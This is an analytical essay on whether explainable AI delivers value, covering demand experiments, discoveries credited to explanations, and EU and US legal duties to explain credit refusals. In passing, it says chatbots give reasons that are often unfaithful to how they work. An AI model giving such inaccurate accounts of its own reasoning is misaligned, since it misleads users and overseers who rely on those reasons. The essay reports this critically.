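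People do not always want explanations, even useful ones. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as a preference not to know whether the system was penalising borrowers for their race or sex. The avoidance faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial or when borrowers' demographic details were hidden.

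Participants who did learn that the system penalised women or non-White borrowers were more likely to reject its most profitable recommendation. Such an explanation may be valuable to borrowers and to society, but a lender has little commercial reason to buy it. In a second experiment, people also undervalued explanations that would have improved their own decisions by adding to what they already knew. Demand for explanations is therefore a poor measure of their usefulness.

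Companies often give a more optimistic picture. In a summary of Chan's work, the Harvard Business School AI Institute cites a figure that 85% of businesses believe transparency is critical to winning consumers' trust. This measures what businesses say they believe about consumers, not what consumers trust or buy, and "transparency" can mean anything from a privacy notice to a full account of a model.

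Forecasts of the market for explainable AI have a similar weakness. Mohammadi and colleagues cite one from Next Move Strategy Consulting, which put the market at $4.4 billion in 2021 and expected it to grow by 18.4% a year to $21.0 billion by 2030. Such a forecast estimates spending on products and services that the forecaster classes as explainable AI, not how many more AI systems companies sell because they explain them. Some of the spending may come from companies that only want to satisfy a regulator. But the forecast probably misses a lot of use, because SHAP and LIME are free.

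The same paper cites a forecast from another firm, IDC, that spending on AI as a whole would grow from $85.3 billion in 2021 to more than $204 billion in 2025, or about 24% a year. The two firms cover different periods and may define their markets differently, but taken at face value, their forecasts imply that explainable AI would grow more slowly than AI in general. We would expect the opposite if a lack of explanations were the main thing holding AI back.

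### A billion users without an explanation

Mohammadi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people are generally reluctant to adopt algorithms they can't interpret. Since then, chatbots have spread quickly, although even the developers of the language models they run on can explain those models only in part. More than a billion people now use AI, many of them through chatbots, so mass adoption doesn't require an accurate account of how a system works.

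Chatbots will nearly always give reasons when asked, though. These reasons are often unfaithful, but they may still make people more comfortable with the product, as the invented explanations did at the lemonade stand. Users can also try a chatbot for free and judge many of its answers directly, by running the code it writes or reading the letter it drafts. Ben David and colleagues saw the same thing on a small scale when explanations stopped mattering after a few days of good advice.

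A hospital choosing a diagnostic system is in a different position from a chatbot user because it can't easily try the system out on patients, may not learn for years whether a prediction was right, and has to answer for mistakes. Mohammadi and colleagues allow for this difference by accepting that people may not care why a voice assistant gave a particular answer. The success of chatbots is therefore weak evidence about hospitals and banks.

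It also can't show whether chatbots would have even more users if they were easier to explain. A company that sells AI to hospitals could test the effect of explanations by offering the same system with and without them to randomly chosen customers, then comparing how many renew their contracts after a year. This would test all three steps at once, and a company that expects explanations to pay for themselves has good reason to try it.

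## Have explanations led to new technology or scientific knowledge?

A hospital may renew its contract for an AI system because it likes the explanations, even if nobody learns anything new from them. Some researchers hope that explanations will also lead to scientific discoveries. A model trained on more data than a person could ever read may have picked up a pattern unknown to science, and explaining the model could reveal it.

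An explanation deserves credit for a discovery if it suggested something people didn't know, somebody tested the suggestion without relying on the model, and the discovery would have been harder to make without the explanation. The last condition is needed because a model's predictions alone can lead to a discovery. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones stop bacteria from growing, then used it to search a library of existing compounds. It gave a high score to halicin, which other researchers had studied as a diabetes drug. The team didn't need to know why the network had scored halicin highly to discover that it killed a wide range of bacteria and worked against infections in mice.

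### Faulty machines in a chip factory

The best evidence that an explanation can be useful comes from a Hitachi ABB factory in Switzerland, which makes transistor chips in a sequence of 200 steps. Some chips fail the final electrical test, and it is often hard to tell which step caused the failure. Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) worked with the company on this problem in *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*. They had 3,614 measurements for each of 1,197 batches, about 1.8 million chips in all. The company converted its yield (the share of chips that pass) to a scale from 0 to 100 to keep the true figure secret.

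The researchers trained a large set of decision trees to predict a batch's yield and calculated a Shapley value for every measurement in every batch. They then scored each step $k$ by

$$\Theta_k = \sum_{j \in P_k} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

Here $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the Shapley value of measurement $j$ in batch $i$, $M$ is the number of batches, and $P_k$ is the set of measurements taken at step $k$. The formula uses absolute values because the aim is to find what makes the yield vary. If a measurement adds 2 points in half the batches and subtracts 2 in the other half, its average effect is 0, but it contributes 2 to the score.

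Most steps scored below 0.1. The two highest scores were for an implantation step, which adds impurities to the silicon (4.18), and an etching step (2.30). Engineers couldn't adjust the measurements at these steps directly, but they could choose which machine did the work, so the researchers averaged the Shapley values for each machine. At the implantation step, one machine averaged +2.40 and the other two averaged −13.40 and −11.42. The etching machines also differed widely.

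Hitachi ABB then made a new batch of 24 wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts the chips. It split them into four groups and treated them identically except at these two steps. The table shows the yield on the converted scale.

| | Worst etching machine | Best etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Best implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

The difference between the worst and best combinations exaggerates the benefit, because most batches had not gone through the worst machines. Compared with the average yield in the earlier data, using the best machines at both steps cut the loss by 21.7%. If 10% of chips had failed before, 7.8% would fail now. The company's experts also suggested physical causes. One type of etching machine scratched the wafers while loading them, and two implantation machines were prone to contamination.

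This was a proper test, though on only one batch, and simpler methods did worse. A lasso formula pointed to the implantation step but not to the etching step. As the table shows, changing the implantation machine added only 0.3 points once a good etching machine was in use, so the lasso missed nearly all of the gain. A single decision tree wrongly indicated that the worst etching machine was not a problem. A simpler alternative would be a table of average yield for every machine at every step. In data set aside for testing, batches that went through both recommended machines had yields 22.7 points higher than the rest, so such a table might well have revealed the problem. But with 200 steps, it would probably also have flagged some machines that were not at fault.

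The company later applied the method to another chip, and the loss fell by 51.3% after engineers changed two etching steps. The company's usual tools had not identified either step, and a lasso that allowed for interactions found nothing. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the factory could have contributed.

Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that the method works from correlations and can only find causes that vary in the data. If an oven always runs at the wrong temperature, the method cannot identify the temperature as a cause.

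### A new class of antibiotics

While the factory learned about its own machines, Wong, Zheng and colleagues used explanations to look for more widely useful knowledge in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024). They measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections, and how toxic the compounds were to human cells. They then trained networks on these results and used them to make predictions for 12,076,365 other compounds.

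For the promising compounds, the researchers looked for a "rationale", a part of the molecule that the network still scored highly on its own. Molecules that share a rationale form a possible class of antibiotics. They tested 283 compounds in the laboratory, and the active ones were concentrated in the classes suggested by rationales. Compounds from one class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

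The discovery is well supported because the laboratory and animal tests didn't depend on the model. It is less clear how much the explanation contributed, since the network's scores had already picked out the promising molecules, as they had with halicin. The rationales added a way to group them, which is useful because chemists can modify a whole family of molecules instead of relying on one. However, chemists can also group high-scoring molecules by shared structure without examining what the network responded to. Comparing the two kinds of grouping would show how much the rationales helped.

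The new class is also a long way from being a medicine. In traditional drug development, about 90% of candidate molecules fail in preclinical work or the first phase of human trials, according to Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026) in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for ideas that nobody had defined in advance, unlike the previous two cases, where people knew what they were looking for. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any person.

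The researchers compared AlphaZero's activations along lines of play it preferred with those along lines it rejected, and looked for directions that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero could study positions that illustrated it and then choose better moves in similar positions. The direction also had to be new, meaning that it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

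Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions chosen to illustrate these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in those positions, all four did better on new positions based on the same concepts.

This is good evidence that strong players can learn something from what the method selects. But the right answer to each puzzle was AlphaZero's own move, so the scores measure how well the players learned to agree with the program. Agreeing with AlphaZero is usually good in chess, but the scores don't show whether the players went on to win more games. Grandmasters already learn from chess programs by studying their moves, without access to the programs' activations. To find out whether the concepts mattered, researchers could give a second group of grandmasters equally difficult AlphaZero positions chosen without using the concepts. With only four players, such a comparison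 could detect only a very large difference.

### Fragments of DNA and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, applies similar methods to medicine. The company studied Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on human DNA and on methylation, a chemical marking that affects how genes work. Its developer, Prima Mente, had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in blood samples from 81 people.

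Goodfire first used probes and found that Pleiades accurately represented each fragment's methylation and length. A sparse autoencoder then split the activations into candidate features, and nine of these accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

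They tested the idea with a much simpler model that didn't use Pleiades. They calculated 2,478 measures of fragment length, such as the share of short fragments in one region of the genome, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They also built simple models from methylation and from the cell types the fragments came from. The table shows each model's AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing) on 25 people from a separate study.

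| Information used by the simple model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be better than the other two. The combined model scored only 0.51 on Parkinson's data, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the pattern could be specific to Alzheimer's. A model that had learned some quirk of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would also fail on Parkinson's data, but the combined model's result on the separate Alzheimer's study makes this explanation less likely. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect something other than the disease and says larger studies are under way.

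Researchers might also have thought of fragment length without Pleiades, since they already study it for the early detection of cancer. Goodfire makes the fairly modest claim that explanations can help scientists decide which of many possible signals to test first. That seems reasonable, but the company has a commercial interest in the claim, and its *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* presents the same work as a customer story. So far, the result is a promising hypothesis rather than a discovery.

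### Has understanding AI systems led to better ones?

Developers could also use explanations to improve AI itself, beyond repairing faults in a particular model. In an early success, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what each layer of the leading image network of the time responded to. The pictures showed that the first layer missed some kinds of detail and the second contained distortions, because the network examined the image in patches that were too large and too far apart. With smaller patches closer together, the network's top five guesses left out the right label for 16.5% of images, down from 18.2%. The pictures helped identify what to change, although developers might have found the same improvement by trying different patch sizes.

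Mechanistic interpretability has also influenced the design of language models. Researchers had discovered attention heads, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used simple tests of this skill to find out why an alternative to attention that needs less computation did worse on language, and then designed a new layer that passed the tests. A small model that combined this layer with two ordinary attention layers predicted text slightly better than a standard model of the same size, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) 1.0 point lower. Larger models of this type generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as standard models. The speedup came mostly from using less attention, which researchers already knew would save computation, but the tests helped them reduce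 attention without losing accuracy.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of an observation leading to a practical gain. A language model can save memory on a long text by keeping only the most recent tokens, but its predictions collapse once the first few tokens are dropped. By examining attention patterns, the researchers found that models give a lot of attention to the first tokens even when these mean nothing important. The attention weights in each head must add up to 1, so some weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. Keeping a few initial tokens along with the recent ones let models handle texts of 4 million tokens, up to 22.2 times faster than the usual workaround. The model still can't use the dropped tokens in between, so the method reduces the computation needed for long texts but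 doesn't help the model recall more of them.

These gains are real but small compared with AI's overall progress. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argues in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly outperformed methods that build in researchers' own understanding. Sutton is mainly criticising attempts to program human knowledge of chess or speech into a system, which is different from studying what a network has learned. Still, the history suggests that AI can improve enormously while people understand it poorly.

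*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, but that growth in computing power contributed even more to the overall improvement. Explanations can account for only some of the better methods, because developers find many of them by trial and error. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer tested several versions of a layer that many language models now use, but offered no explanation for why those versions worked.

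### The explanations that led nowhere

Even a much longer list of successes wouldn't show how often explanations lead to discoveries, which a laboratory needs to know when deciding whether to spend a year explaining its model. Four successes could come from eight attempts or from 400. The published record might look the same either way, because researchers rarely write papers about saliency maps that gave them no ideas, and companies don't publish customer stories about failed projects.

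Failures can also go unreported within a successful project. Researchers who examine a model in twenty ways may describe only the one that pointed to something interesting. A test on new data can confirm that the finding is real, as the new batch of wafers did, but it doesn't show how many other ideas the researchers dropped.

To measure the success rate, a team could write down every hypothesis its explanations suggest before testing any of them. It could then ask for the same number of hypotheses from experts who have seen the data and the model's predictions but not the explanations. Someone who doesn't know where each hypothesis came from would test them all. If 12 of 50 hypotheses from the explanations held up, compared with 9 of 50 from the experts, the explanations would have led to about three extra discoveries. The team could weigh those three against the time and money spent producing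 the explanations.

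## Do legal duties to explain make the use of AI more responsible?

A laboratory can stop trying to explain its model if it gains nothing from doing so, but a bank that refuses a loan often has to explain its decision, because European and US law can entitle the applicant to reasons. The applicant who scored 48 when she needed 60 could ask for different things depending on where she lives, whether a person took part in the decision and, in the EU, when the decision was made.

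### What an applicant in the EU can ask for now

When a bank makes a significant decision about a customer solely by automated means, the customer's strongest rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 entitles the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the customer's consent. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, the customer can also give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

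The bank can't avoid these duties by buying its scores from another company. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) about the credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rule probably doesn't cover a loan officer who treats the score as one factor among several.

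In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU clarified what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she tried to find out why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit and said it had weighted certain data about her equally, neither of which could have explained the refusal.

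The Court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people couldn't follow either. But a company must still explain its model, even if the model is complicated. The Court added that, for a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

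Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This requirement may be the most useful part of the judgment, because a court with an expert could check an explanation against the real calculation, which CK had no way to do.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

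The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess credit. Article 13 requires developers to give the organisations that use these systems enough information to interpret their output. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed this requirement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

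The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out the affected person's own right to ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision only has to be based on the system's output, so the right can apply even when a loan officer used the score and then made the decision herself. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most in cases outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

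The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and no later date applies to this article. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The Act also exempts the operators of high-risk systems introduced before then, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers every bank that keeps its present credit model. A lawyer could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in an annex, and that the list already exists. A court may have to settle this, so the GDPR is the safer basis for applicants who can use it.

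### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants a statement of specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this applies even if a lender's algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons. In a second circular (2023), the CFPB stated that lenders may not rely on a reason from the official sample forms if it doesn't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

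The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The circular only interpreted the law, so withdrawing it did not remove the duty to give reasons. But the withdrawal left lenders with less official guidance on complex models, and some may take it as a sign that enforcement will be lighter.

Here is what the refused applicant could get from each rule in December 2026:

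| Rule | Does it apply now? | What she could learn | What she could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, if the decision was automated | Which of her data the bank used and how they led to the refusal | Correct her data, ask for a person to intervene, contest the refusal |
| AI Act, Article 13 | No, not until 2 December 2027 | Nothing directly, because the information goes to the bank | Nothing directly |
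| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally yes, but perhaps not to models already in use | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Use the explanation in a complaint, though the article itself gives no right to a new decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes | The specific reasons for the refusal | Correct a mistake or apply again, though the duty to give reasons doesn't oblige the bank to reconsider |

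The GDPR row could still change, because the European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation when the Omnibus became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### When is a counterfactual useful advice?

Suppose the bank replies that the applicant would have scored 60 if her debts had been $4,000 lower. If its records include a loan she has already repaid, she can have them corrected and ask for a new decision. If the records are right, she can pay off $4,000 and apply again.

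The second plan may fail even though the bank's statement was true. The bank changed her debts in the model and kept everything else the same, but she has to get the $4,000 from somewhere. If she takes it from her savings, and the model deducts 5 points for the lower balance, she will score 55 and the bank will refuse her again. The bank could give better advice by running the model on her application as it would look after the payment.

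The change also has to be one the applicant can make. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of counterfactuals for borrowers. In one, a mortgage would have been approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower, which many people could achieve. In the other, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. That explains the refusal clearly, but few people can get a 50% pay rise.

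Advice can also go out of date. If an applicant needs two more years of credit history, the bank may have a new model or a higher threshold by the time she has it. The bank could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. It might hesitate, because the changes suggested by a counterfactual explanation would raise her score but wouldn't necessarily make her more likely to repay. For example, closing an unused credit card might gain her 12 points and get her a loan she can't afford.

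A counterfactual is a much weaker basis for contesting the decision. If the model also lowered her score because of her neighbourhood, the statement about her debts would still be true, and she might never learn of her strongest ground for a challenge. The CJEU requires that she be able to understand which of her data the bank used, so a national court should be wary of accepting a single counterfactual as a full explanation.

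### Do explanations expose discrimination?

Lawmakers and companies often assume that people who see a system's reasons will notice when it discriminates. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022; final version 2024) tested this in a randomised online experiment. Participants read short biographies and decided, with the help of an AI recommendation, whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI's mistakes followed gender stereotypes. For example, it labelled female professors as teachers.

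One group saw explanations that highlighted gendered words, another saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, and a third saw no explanations. To produce the two kinds of explanation, the researchers trained two models with different vocabularies. Both models made the same recommendations, so any difference between the groups came from the explanations.

Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* found that explanations did not make people more accurate or better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. People who saw gendered words highlighted overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words highlighted. They mostly overruled it against the stereotype, for example by changing its recommendation for a woman from teacher to professor, whether or not the AI had been right.

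This spread the errors more evenly between men and women but did not reduce their number. Suppose the AI labels 20 women as teachers, but 10 of them are professors. If people change four of these labels without knowing which are wrong, they will on average correct two and spoil two. Accuracy stays the same, but two fewer female professors are labelled as teachers. Someone who measured only the gap in errors between men and women could wrongly conclude that the explanations had helped people find the AI's mistakes.

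The job-related explanations had the opposite effect. People followed the stereotyped recommendations, and the gap in errors between men and women grew. This result is more worrying for banks, because a lender can easily remove sex from its model and still discriminate through inputs correlated with it. Its explanations would then mention only sensible factors such as income and debts, and staff would have less reason to question them. A company can also deliberately make an explanation look fairer than the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate black boxes to give misleading explanations.

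Schoeffer and colleagues studied people making decisions, not people affected by them, and the task, guessing occupations online, is very different from lending money. A refused applicant can spot errors in her data more easily than a loan officer can, because she knows which debts she has repaid, but she is less able to detect discrimination because she sees only her own case.

### Do notices lead to successful challenges?

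An explanation could help a loan applicant even if it never helps the loan officer, but only if the applicant uses it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 10% of them ask for reasons, half of those contest the refusal, and half of the challenges succeed. The bank would then correct 25 of its mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment could not measure the real percentages, and neither the CJEU judgment nor the paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reports any. The legal texts establish a right to reasons, but they are not evidence that this right changes outcomes.

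CK's case shows how hard it can be to use such a right. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her enough information. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce that decision, then concluded that the company had done enough, although the company had given her nothing more. She went to court again, and the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after her first victory. The case then had to return to the court in Vienna. These proceedings concerned only her right to an explanation and did not address whether the refusal was correct.

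One case can't show what usually happens. CK's persistence has made it easier for others to get an answer, but few people would spend years in court over a €10 phone contract. Companies are more likely to give useful explanations if regulators check them without waiting for somebody to sue.

A regulator could find out whether the notices work by asking lenders to report how many applicants request reasons, contest refusals and win. It could also have a few large lenders send randomly chosen applicants either a short list of reasons or a fuller explanation with instructions for appealing, then compare how many wrong refusals each lender reverses. More appeals alone would not show that a notice works, because a badly written one could also lead to many hopeless appeals.

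### What financial supervisors want

Supervisors, by contrast, want explanations so they can tell whether a bank understands its own risks. The paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues is the most useful account of this problem. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published it, but the views are the writers' own.

The paper reports that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain AI models used for critical activities. But only a couple of the guidelines it reviewed on managing models, from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, explicitly mention explainability. Others imply it, for example by expecting a bank's board to understand its models well enough to challenge them. The guidelines also apply more strictly to riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain is likely to be rated high-risk. The paper notes that explainability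 therefore matters most for models that lack it.

Many firms would struggle to meet such expectations because they buy their models from other companies. In a 2024 survey by UK regulators, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The UAE's central bank says a firm should not treat such a model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. But US guidance lets banks compensate for a limited understanding by relying more on other checks, such as changing the inputs to see how the output responds.

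Pérez-Cruz and colleagues lean towards the more flexible approach. They accept that current explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable, and suggest that developers should have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Supervisors could then allow a model that is somewhat less explainable than they would normally require if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. In return, the bank would test it often, monitor its outputs and be ready to switch it off quickly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit where the bank uses them or set a minimum for the results.

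This is a sensible compromise where the bank bears most of the risk. It works less well for refused applicants, who gain little from a model's better average performance if it is wrong about them. A supervisor's permission also wouldn't release a bank from the GDPR, since the CJEU held that complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain. A bank could therefore satisfy its supervisor with a model it can't lawfully use to refuse loans automatically. Human oversight, one of the proposed safeguards, is weaker than it sounds because even specialists often follow wrong AI advice.

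### Are people owed reasons anyway?

Some people defend the duty to explain on grounds other than accuracy. When a court rules against someone, it owes her its reasons even if writing them down doesn't change the verdict. She can then judge whether it treated her properly and decide what to do next. A bank has less power than a court, but it can still keep her from buying a home by refusing a loan. The CJEU takes the related view that the right to contest a decision doesn't fully serve its purpose if people can't understand the reasons for the decision before they contest it.

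This is a good argument for giving reasons, but only if they are true. An applicant who receives a convincing false reason may be worse off than one who receives none, because she will stop looking for the real reason. The argument also doesn't settle how much a bank should have to explain. Full explanations can be costly, and requiring them could even leave customers worse off, as in the economic model of two competing lenders.

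The main objection to legal duties to explain is that testing and audits would protect people better. Suppose a bank refuses loans to 20% of women who would have repaid them, but only 10% of men who would have. Every refused woman could get a truthful letter about her debts or credit history, and none could detect the difference in refusal rates from her own letter. An auditor might detect it by comparing thousands of applications. She could also change only the applicant's sex, or an input closely correlated with it, and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

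Audits also have problems. A bank never learns which refused applicants would have repaid, so the auditor has to estimate the 20% and the 10%. She may also need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council let more organisations use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. The Omnibus also gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights access to the documentation that companies must keep under the AI Act.

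Audits would probably prevent more discrimination than legal duties to explain, because audits can lead a bank to correct its model for everyone. But a bank could easily pass an audit even if its records wrongly show that one applicant still owes $4,000. The applicant is the person most likely to spot that mistake, and she can do so only if the bank shows her the information it used.
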